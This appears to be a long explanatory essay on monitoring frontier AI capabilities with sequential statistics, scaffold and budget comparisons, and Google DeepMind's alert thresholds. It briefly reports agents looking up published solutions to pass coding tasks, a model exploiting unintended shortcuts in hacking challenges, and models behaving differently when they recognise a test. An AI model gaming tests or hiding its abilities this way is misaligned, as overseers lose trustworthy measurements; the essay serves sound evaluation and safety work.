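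One version caused false alarms in three of 24 audits (12.5%) at two of the tolerances. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a true rate of 5%. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so the result is even less surprising than they suggest. Their estimates of the distance for heavily altered models kept rising as they added data, so a tolerance ε has a clear meaning only for a given network and number of prompts.

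The translation experiment is closer to a capability test. Its tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt, about 0.0072. The examples raised Llama 3's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya 23, a multilingual model of the same size, scored 0.297. The audit distinguished it from Llama 3 after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

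With larger models, an audit whose tolerance was chosen in the same way missed a big improvement. Worked examples raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, which raised the tolerance to 0.060. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, over 50% higher than Llama 3 with the simple prompt, yet none of ten audits with up to 600 prompts raised an alarm. A developer who regards better prompting as harmless may accept this. For a dangerous ability, the tolerance should be based on the smallest gain that would cause concern, even if a change of prompt can easily produce that gain.

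### The cost of a long quiet period

A gambler who bets on a change before it happens loses money. In the capability example, log wealth falls by 0.0542 per attempt while the success rate stays at 20%. After 200 attempts at that rate, with 40 successes and 160 failures, wealth is down to 0.00002. If the rate then jumps to 35%, wealth takes about 230 attempts to reach 20, instead of the 49 it would take starting from 1. Each further attempt before the jump adds almost one more to the delay, so after a year or two without a change the alarm is too slow to be of practical use.

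The solution is to keep starting again. Imagine that a new gambler arrives before every attempt with a stake of 1 and makes the same bets as everyone else. Those who came early are ruined by the time of the change, but the one who arrives just then has lost nothing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this into a general method. The total wealth of all the gamblers, M, is easy to update. If L is the latest multiplier (1.75 or 0.8125 here), then

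M_n = L_n × (M_{n−1} + 1), starting from M_0 = 0.

They call M an e-detector. A variant replaces M_{n−1} + 1 with the larger of M_{n−1} and 1, so it tracks only the richest gambler's wealth. In this example, the variant is the CUSUM on a different scale.

Restarting replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length, which is the average number of attempts before a false alarm. If the model hasn't changed, then after n attempts, n gamblers have each brought in one unit and can expect to hold at most n units in total. They hold at least 1/α when the alarm goes off, so the average run length is at least 1/α attempts. An alarm limit of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 attempts between false alarms, so the tester needs a much higher limit. With a limit of 1,000, the average in this example is between 1,000 and about 1,750 attempts. At 50 attempts a month, that is an average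 of at least 20 months between false alarms.

The audit can also restart and keep the lifetime guarantee, but the gamblers' stakes must then shrink so that they never add up to more than 1, and later gamblers need longer to reach 20. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest stakes proportional to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²) for the gambler who arrives at attempt s. The table compares approximate delays for a jump from 20% to 35%. The delays in the last two columns count only the gambler who arrives at the change, and the other gamblers' money can only shorten them.

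| Quiet attempts before the change | One bet, alarm at 20 | Shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | E-detector, alarm at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 58 | 113 |
| 200 | 227 | 205 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 939 | 239 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 272 | 113 |
| False alarms | at most 5% ever | at most 5% ever | one per 1,000 attempts or more |

A lifetime guarantee is unnecessary for a model that its developer will replace within a year or so. Saha and Ramdas show that the chance of an e-detector with limit A raising a false alarm within m attempts is at most m/A, which suits this case. With 600 attempts a year and an accepted false-alarm risk of 5% for the year, A is 12,000, and the delay in detecting a change is at most about 154 attempts, whenever the change occurs.

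E-detectors don't need a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that no game was won by more than 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games. The alarm for an improvement came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems of this kind.

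### Tracking a rise in risk

An uncertain baseline causes false alarms here, as it does with control charts. If the 20% baseline was estimated from 200 earlier attempts, the true rate could be 25%, and the chance of a false alarm at some point would then be about 40% instead of 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this in a test for deployed models that applies when the correct answers become known, immediately or later. They test whether the risk, meaning the average of any bounded measure of error, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper limit on the old risk from data collected before deployment. They then use the new data to keep updating a lower limit on the current risk that holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of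 the two limits' error rates.

The same idea applies to a rise in ability. The tester bets against the baseline's upper limit instead of its estimate, and splits the 5% equally between the baseline and the bets, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 40. If the baseline comes from 1,000 attempts, its upper limit is about 22.5%, and the alarm takes about 92 attempts on average to sound after a rise to 35%. If it comes from 200 attempts, the upper limit is 25.5% and the average wait is about 166 attempts. The wait was 49 attempts with a perfectly known baseline, so using fewer attempts to measure the baseline means every later test needs more attempts to detect the same rise.

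Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should sound only for harmful changes. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, distorted the images in various ways and tested for a 10% rise in errors. Only sliding the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it is perhaps the mildest distortion to a human eye. A test for any change in the images would have raised alarms about the harmless distortions too.

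Their method can follow a risk that drifts, but it then tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period dilutes a late rise. They too suggest starting a new test at every step, which again replaces the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length.

### Monitoring without correct answers

In ordinary use, nobody checks most of a model's answers. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They use its predictions only to pick out the cases most likely to have large errors, not to estimate the size of those errors, and they raise an alarm when the share of such cases rises too far. In tests on four datasets with artificial shifts, their method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the predicted errors directly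 caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false.

On US census data, with real differences between states and years, the method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, though 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee assumes that the second model will flag harmless cases no more often after deployment than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but nobody can check it after deployment without the missing answers.

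When a test of a language model has no answer key, another language model, called the judge, usually grades the answers. The judge can change as well as the model being tested. To tell these changes apart, Li sets aside a fixed group of "anchor" answers that humans have graded, and regularly asks the current judge to grade a random one again. The anchors never change, so a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. A second e-process tracks that gap. When Li replaced one version of the Gemini judge with another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the main alarm, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

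### Reused tasks and retired baselines

Ville's inequality requires that an unchanged system's chance of success on the next attempt be at most 20%, given everything that has happened so far. New tasks drawn at random from a large pool meet this condition, but a fixed list may not. Suppose an unchanged system always solves the same ten of 50 tasks and never the other 40. Its success rate is 20%, but if those ten tasks come first, wealth passes 20 on the sixth attempt.

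The tester can fix this by drawing each task at random from the 50 and choosing the bet before the draw, much as Li does with the anchors. The baseline must then be the success rate on those 50 tasks. If it comes from a larger pool whose tasks happen to be harder, more attempts won't average out the error. The same applies to Richter's audit if it cycles through a small set of prompts.

Reusing tasks also gives them time to leak into training data. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for more efficient evaluations based on e-processes, assumes that the model is fixed before the tester draws the tasks. An update trained on leaked tasks breaks that assumption, and its higher score may reflect memory instead of ability. Faults that affect many attempts in a row make the results dependent, so one success makes the next more likely. Xie suggests defining a change in terms of what past results predict, which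 allows for this dependence but requires the tester to model it.

Richter's audit also requires the baseline model to still answer prompts. Providers retire old versions, but an outside auditor can save the old model's answers before that happens. Each saved answer can be used for only one comparison with a new answer to the same prompt, so 2,000 saved answers last 20 months at 100 prompts a month. Server problems on the day of collection can affect the saved answers, so it is safer to collect them over several weeks. Saving answers is unnecessary for an open-weight model, because the auditor can keep a copy of the model and run it for each comparison.

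## When a new scaffold or prompt raises the score

A paired comparison or an audit works only if the tester measures both systems in the same way. On October 3, 2025, Scale AI, the company that built SWE-Bench Pro, changed how it measured. Its notes on *SWE-Bench Pro* explained that the published scores came from runs limited to $2 and 50 turns per task, and that these limits had held the models back. (A turn is one action by the model, such as running a command, and the reply.) Scale started new runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. The 731 public tasks and the scaffold, SWE-Agent, stayed the same. The revised *SWE-Bench Pro* paper gives both sets of scores:

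| Model | 50 turns, $2 a task | 250 turns, no cost limit | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 25.1 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.9 points |

Sonnet 4's rise is about 11 times its standard error, so it would have set off any of the alarms described so far. The new limits also narrowly reversed the order of the two models. GPT-5's rise is less certain, because an early results page for the *SWE-Bench Pro* runs with 250 turns put GPT-5 at 36.3%. Under the old limits, GPT-5 submitted nothing on 394 of the 541 failed tasks that a judge model classified. The judge labelled nearly all of these as tool misuse, but the later rise suggests that many runs needed more turns or money.

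Raising a limit helps only while the limit is cutting runs short. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Nearly doubling the budget from 250 turns (about 16 million tokens, by their estimate) added only 0.3 points on average. On 12 research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added 11.7 points. A tester can raise the budget until the score levels off, but has to repeat this for new models, which often make better use of extra tokens.

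### Has the model changed, or what people can do with it?

Sonnet 4 was the same model in both sets of runs, so an alarm that the model had improved would have been false. Scale's new limits didn't give users any new ability either, because anyone willing to pay could already have run the model for 250 turns. The new limits showed that the earlier score had been too low. Users do gain something if somebody publishes a better scaffold or the price of tokens falls. For misuse, an earlier score that was too low and a new gain for users both need a response, because attackers don't keep to a tester's limits and can get more from a model without changing its weights.

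In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. These runs cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could cross a risk threshold.

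AISI also tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to do it. With the limit held at 10 million, the average number of steps completed in the network attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later.

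A low token budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. The best models had an 80% chance of completing a task of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and a task of 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A monthly probe with a low, fixed budget would therefore understate the gains its alarm is meant to detect.

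### How much a scaffold matters

Changing the scaffold can affect the score as much as changing the budget. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a specialised agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 34-point gaps between a coding scaffold and a general-purpose one for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

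The effect of a scaffold also varies by model. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 with a plain command-line scaffold and with OpenAI's Codex. Switching to Codex raised the largest model's score from 50.5% to 54.7% and the smallest model's from 37.4% to 52.1%.

Some testers have found little or no effect. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found no significant gain when it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, or GPT-5 in Codex, instead of in its own scaffolds. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. That ratio partly reflects which models and scaffolds they chose, since the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude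 Opus 4.6 while the four scaffolds were all established ones. A new scaffold probably helps most when the old one was limiting the model, which a tester can find out only by running both.

### Four cells instead of two

When the model and the scaffold change in the same month, a comparison with last month's score can't separate their effects. The tester can separate them with a bridging design, running the old and new models under both scaffolds with the same tasks and budget.

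A real example comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, compares the team's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code. The scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard come from one run each and correspond to these numbers of solved tasks out of 45:

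| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 (51%) | 19 (42%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 (42%) | 35 (78%) |

Changing only the model lowered the score by four tasks, and so did changing only the scaffold. Changing both raised it by 12. The interaction, which measures how far the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones, is

35 − 19 − 19 + 23 = 20 tasks,

or 44 percentage points. Its standard error is about 14 points if the four runs are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The separate falls of four tasks are well within the noise. The team did not know the cause, but suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might hinder stronger models.

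Most bridges should give less dramatic results. Suppose a probe of 400 tasks gives these invented scores:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Effect of the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| New model | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| Effect of the model | 3 points | 6 points | |

The score has risen by 18 points in total. When each effect is averaged over both settings of the other factor, the scaffold accounts for 13.5 points and the model for 4.5. The interaction is three points. On CORE-Bench, the same averaging would credit the model and the scaffold with 13 points each, which would hide that neither helped alone. *MedicalHarness* (2026) extends the method to any number of models and scaffolds and separates out the variation between repeated runs.

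The standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(f/N), where f is the flip rate and N is the number of tasks. If 20% of tasks flip between models and 30% between scaffolds, the standard errors are 2.2 and 2.7 points. The scaffold's effect is then clear. The model's gain is 2.7 standard errors under the new scaffold but only 1.3 under the old one, so a tester who had kept the old scaffold would probably not have raised an alarm. The difference between those two gains, the interaction, could easily be due to chance. If the noise in the two model comparisons is independent, detecting a three-point interaction with 80% power would take about 2,700 tasks, twice as many as an ordinary three-point difference at the same flip rate.

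Running a model under both the old and new scaffolds is of little use if the comparison covers only a few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models under four scaffolds with 15 customer-service tasks each. One model's score varied by 27 points between scaffolds, but that was a difference of only four tasks, and no paired test came close to statistical significance.

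A bridge with one model is also risky, because a new scaffold can affect models differently. Newer entries on the *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard use a simpler scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and Scale's notes on the benchmark mention comparable results from the old and new scaffolds on Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, a check with Opus 4.1 alone would have shown a slight loss from switching to Claude Code and missed the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5.

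### Starting a new baseline without losing the old alarms

After the bridge, the tester needs a baseline for the new scaffold. In the example, the old model's score under the new scaffold, 52%, is a better choice than the new system's first score, 58%. The chart then starts with a rise of six points, which is the new model's gain. Using 58% would build that gain into the baseline, and no later comparison would show it.

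If experts chose a threshold because a system that reaches it would be dangerous, the threshold should stay where it is. If they decided that the system needs safeguards once it solves 50% of these tasks, it now needs them, even though the scaffold accounts for most of the rise.

Resetting the old chart's CUSUM to zero when the scaffold changes would also discard evidence. Suppose months of slightly high scores had raised the sum to 40, against an alarm limit of 51. Instead of resetting it, the tester can keep running the old scaffold alongside the new one until the sum crosses the limit or falls back. An alarm that has already gone off should stay open until somebody explains it. Otherwise, a developer could clear it just by changing the scaffold.

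Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks, does part of this. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its coding benchmark and re-tested key models, whose scores rose significantly. The *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only the new version's scores by default, and a dated log explains each change.

Bridges work best with an anchor set, a group of tasks that stays fixed while other parts of the test change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that differences in task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variation in agents' scores, more than any other source. Using the same tasks removes most of that variation from the comparison.

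Errors build up when scores are linked across several scaffold changes. If the estimated effect of each change has a standard error of 2.7 points, the estimated total effect of four changes has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Keeping an open-weight model as a permanent reference helps because the tester can run it under the first and latest scaffolds and compare them directly. This comparison can't show how the new scaffold would affect a different model's score.

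### The best of 20 prompts

Testers also try different prompts, which can raise a score or lower it, as Anthropic's word limits did in April 2026. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks each and reports the best result. If every prompt has a true success rate of 20%, the coin-toss formula gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points.

Suppose 20 prompts are each tested on the same number of tasks, 100, and each has a true success rate of 20%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score between 27% and 28% on average, even though it is no better than the others. A single prompt has a 3.4% chance of solving 28 or more tasks by luck, while the best of 20 has a chance of about 50%. Comparing the best prompt's score with a baseline from one prompt would therefore often produce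 false alarms.

The remedy is to retest the winner on fresh tasks and report only the new score. If all the prompts are equally good, the retest will average 20%. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of three points, the winner will score about 29% at first and 23% on the retest, so most but not all of its apparent advantage was luck. Fresh tasks are better than repeated attempts at the old ones because a prompt may suit the specific tasks the tester used to choose it.

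In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. They chose a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points in either direction, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

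Looking for the best prompt is also useful because an attacker will do the same, and may spend longer on it than the tester. Suppose 19 prompts have a true rate of 20% and one has a rate of 35%. The average is 20.75%, which looks like no change, yet anyone who finds the good prompt has a much more capable system. Attackers can also try again when they can see that an attempt has failed. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, letting models submit repeatedly raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by 14.4 points.

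A monitoring programme therefore needs two series of scores. One uses a fixed prompt, scaffold and budget, and its control chart shows whether the model has changed. For the other, the tester searches for the setup that performs best, retests it on fresh tasks, and compares the retest score with the level considered dangerous. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a similar division, with a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of what AI can do. To compare the best scores of two models, the tester needs to do the same amount of searching for each. Even a thorough search can miss a better prompt, which is one reason to include an allowance for elicitation in the safety buffer.

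### Ceilings, leaks and new tasks

A test that was hard enough last year may now be too easy. Shi and colleagues found that the best models scored above 90% on 13 of their 54 benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on AISI's hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

An alarm can become almost impossible to trigger when the baseline score is close to the maximum. If the baseline is 97% and the smallest gain of concern is five points, the score cannot rise by that much. With a CUSUM allowance of half that gain, or 2.5 points, a perfect score would add only 0.5 to the sum, so reaching an alarm limit of 10 would take at least 20 perfect rounds. The tester has to add harder tasks while the old ones still distinguish between models, so that both sets can be run together for a few rounds.

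The ceiling can also be well below 100%, because some tasks are broken. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks in their collection, they rejected about a third as broken. On CORE-Bench, correcting the grading and removing one impossible task raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The errors were much less apparent when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks. A tester who corrects only the latest results would see a false gain of 17 points, so the baseline's saved answers need the same corrections.

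Answers can leak during a test as well as into training data. CAIS found that agents with unrestricted access to a command line could look up the published solution in a project's version history or on the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the solutions. A new scaffold that gives an agent more tools can open such a leak, and evaluators using a bridging design would then mistake the higher score for a gain in ability from the scaffold. The best protection is to read a sample of the newly successful runs.

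Leaks into training data are harder to see, but private tasks can reveal them. Scale keeps a private set of 858 *SWE-Bench Pro* tasks, drawn from other software projects, to check for overfitting. Suppose a new model gains ten points on the 731 public tasks but only three on the private ones. With a flip rate of 20% on both sets, the seven-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so leakage or tuning to the public tasks is a likely explanation. Private tasks don't stay secret indefinitely, because testing a model through its provider's servers means sending the provider the tasks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make scores a poor guide to ability.

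Regularly replacing some of the tasks limits the damage from leaks, but the tester then has to adjust the baseline for the change in difficulty. Suppose a tester replaces 50 of 200 tasks, and an unchanged system solves 60% of the removed tasks but only 44% of the new ones, which lowers its overall score by four points. The tester can measure this drop before the switch by running the removed and new tasks several times on the same system, then lower the baseline by the same amount. But if the removed tasks had leaked, part of the 16-point gap comes from memorization rather than difficulty, and lowering the baseline by the full four points would make the next rise look larger than it is. The anchor tasks stay in use longest, so they should be private from the start.

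## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the time between tests

Even with a sound baseline, testers must decide how close a score may come to a dangerous level before someone acts. An alarm set at that level can come too late, because a system may cross it just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Google DeepMind sets its alarm lower, so that it should go off at least one test before a system reaches the dangerous level. The company published this idea in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on April 17 and was still the newest on the company's public list in late July.

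Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimal set of abilities it would need. Three of the four areas covered concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The fourth is machine learning research, because a model that speeds up AI development could make the other risks harder to manage.

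Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover significant rather than severe risks. They exist for the weapons threats and for machine learning research and misalignment, where a model might act against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level in these areas, but only against critical levels for cyberattacks and manipulation.

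Staff judge how near a model is to a level with early warning evaluations, which test specific dangerous scenarios using the kind of scaffold and token budget that a real attacker might have. Each critical level has an alert threshold, which is meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. It can combine test results with expert opinion, so it need not be a single score. The procedure runs as follows:

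1. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.
2. When a later version finishes post-training (the further training that shapes a model's skills and behavior), staff do a lighter check of its general benchmark scores, size and origin. They may add shortened early warning evaluations.
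3. A second full assessment follows if the version is materially more capable and Google DeepMind believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.
4. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

The lighter check compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so it can detect a material rise that builds up over several small updates. A moving baseline, like the one the hourly endpoint checks use, would tend to miss that rise.

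The third step requires more judgment because a large gain alone is not enough. It also applies only to new versions, so a better scaffold built outside the company would not trigger it. Google DeepMind does review outside evaluations and evidence from use after release, and it may test more often if progress is fast.

### Eleven of 12 challenges

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had both reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the alert threshold by more, solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in a set of 50, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

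Those challenges test single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. To check the critical level, the company used 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level, judged it acceptable to deploy and kept its cyber safeguards in place. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* notes that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold too.

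The rise from six to 11 is less certain than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges. Experts read the transcripts and decided that it could probably have solved both properly, so they counted them, which was the right choice for a dangerous ability. If Gemini 3 Pro gained five challenges and lost none, the exact paired test gives a 3.1% probability of a gain that large by chance. Without the two challenges, the gain would be three and the probability 12.5%.

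The number of attempts also affects the score. Google DeepMind makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200. Comparisons between models are therefore reliable only if the models had the same number of attempts.

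The score of zero out of 13 is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete such attacks reliably. It is weaker evidence against occasional success, since a model able to solve a fifth of similar challenges would still score zero about one time in 18. The score also does not show how far the model was from the critical level, because a model that fails at the first stage scores the same as one that fails at the last. The AI Security Institute's count of steps completed in a simulated attack would distinguish the two.

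Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and used lighter checks on the final version. General capability tests showed no material change, and a few extra weapons tests gave no reason to repeat the full set. This saves time, but the earlier results apply to the final version only if the lighter checks had enough statistical power to detect a change that mattered.

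### How long a company may wait

In the framework's first version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for more efficient methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By February 2025 it had dropped these intervals and intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. The rules in version 3.1 tie assessments to events and set no interval.

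Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, also combined compute with time, and its second, in 2024, doubled the time allowed between tests. The company now commits to regular risk reports instead. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies sign to show that they comply with EU law, uses both events and time.

| Policy | Event that starts a new assessment | Time limit |
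|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | A material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | None fixed |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute | Three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not tied to compute | A risk report every three to six months |
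| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | An updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

Google DeepMind's rule of testing after every sixfold increase in compute was closer to Anthropic's fourfold rule than it appears. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings and fourfold is two, so if each doubling added five points to a score, the score would rise by about 13 points between tests under Google DeepMind's rule and by ten under Anthropic's.

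A compute limit covers new training, while a time limit also covers better prompts and scaffolds for a model that nobody has retrained. Event-based rules can cover these improvements too if the list of events is broad enough. The EU Code's examples include new tools and more computing power at the time of use. A deadline for a report protects less than a deadline for a test, unless the report has to contain new results.

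### How low to set the alert

The first version of the framework allowed for the time between tests with a safety buffer, the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google DeepMind has not published a formula for it, but the buffer has to cover everything that could separate a score just below the alert from a dangerous system at the next test. If C is the critical score, the alert threshold is

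A = C − (gT + E + M),

where g is the expected growth per month, T is the number of months between tests, E is the gain that better elicitation could bring, and M is the measurement error.

For example, a probe might have 200 tasks and a critical score of 60%. If the score rises by four points a month and the tests are three months apart, it rises 12 points between tests. The tester adds ten points for prompts and scaffolds they have not found, and 6.6 points for error, which is two standard errors at a score near 31%. The buffer is then 28.6 points, so the alert threshold is 31.4%.

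Suppose a system scores 31%, just too low to trigger an alarm. Its true success rate with the tester's scaffold might be nearly 38%. A better scaffold could raise that to nearly 48%, and three months of growth could then raise it to nearly 60%. The next test would therefore come just before the system reaches the critical level.

Longer intervals soon use up the whole scale. The table keeps the 16.6 points for elicitation and error fixed:

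| Months between tests | Alert if the score grows 4 points a month | Alert if it grows 8 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% |
| 3 | 31% | 19% |
| 6 | 19% | Below zero |
| 12 | Below zero | Below zero |

If the alert threshold were below zero, the alarm would always be on. At eight points a month, a company with this probe would have to test at least every five months for the alert to be of any use.

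The largest measurement error and the largest elicitation gain will rarely occur together, so the formula is cautious in that respect. But it is not cautious enough about growth, which will exceed its expected value about half the time. If growth were six points a month instead of four, the system in the example could reach nearly 66% before the next test. To protect against this, a company should use a high estimate of growth instead of the average.

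In the worst case, the buffer also leaves no time to respond, because the first alarm sounds as the system reaches the critical level. If new safeguards take two months to build, the buffer needs another eight points, and the alert threshold drops from 31% to 23%. But most alarms will come early. With ordinary growth and no improvement in elicitation, a system that scores 31% is about seven months away from 60%.

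The elicitation allowance should differ by risk. Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, which calls for conservative tests. A smaller allowance is reasonable for machine learning research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff. For the same reason, it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence there.

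Under version 3.1, T no longer has a fixed value. If the lighter checks reliably catch any rise of six points or more, the allowance for growth can fall from 12 points to six, and the alert threshold can rise to 37%. But the elicitation allowance then has to cover all the time until the next full assessment, however long that is. As of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind kept checking new versions of a model until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. If a version stays deployed unchanged for a year, it may be used with a year's worth of new scaffolds without triggering a full assessment.

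### The highest danger that the tests find

The formula assumes that the probe measures with some error, but tests for dangerous abilities can also be missing for part of the scale. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places all dangers on one scale, y, where y_t is the system's true level at time t. A test sensitivity function, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each part of the scale. Over a short stretch of length dy, the tests detect the ability with a probability of about r(y)dy.

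The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has found the danger. Tests for levels above y_t always fail. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is then

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

The estimate can be as low as x only if every test between x and the true level misses. The chance of this falls exponentially with the total sensitivity between those two levels. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/k below the true level.

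The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative by Bova and colleagues' formula, because the estimate can never exceed the true level, although they call it positive. The chance of missing a threshold crossing at y* is F(y*), the probability that all the tests between the threshold and the true level miss. The lag is the time from the crossing to its detection.

In their simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the danger rises by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.

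| Coverage of the scale | Sensitive tests: average lag | Sensitive tests: crossing missed | Weak tests: average lag | Weak tests: crossing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even throughout | 0.5 steps | Under 0.01% | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | 40% |

When coverage drops, the weak tests miss 40% of crossings. Their average lag still falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it includes only the crossings that the tests eventually detect. A company that reported only its average delay would appear to have improved.

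If the threshold lies above the point where coverage drops, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Reversing the coverage, with few tests below level 6 and many above, adds about one step to the lag. Evaluators badly underestimate the danger until that lag ends. With no tests around the threshold, the chance of detection stays at zero until the system reaches the next group of tests.

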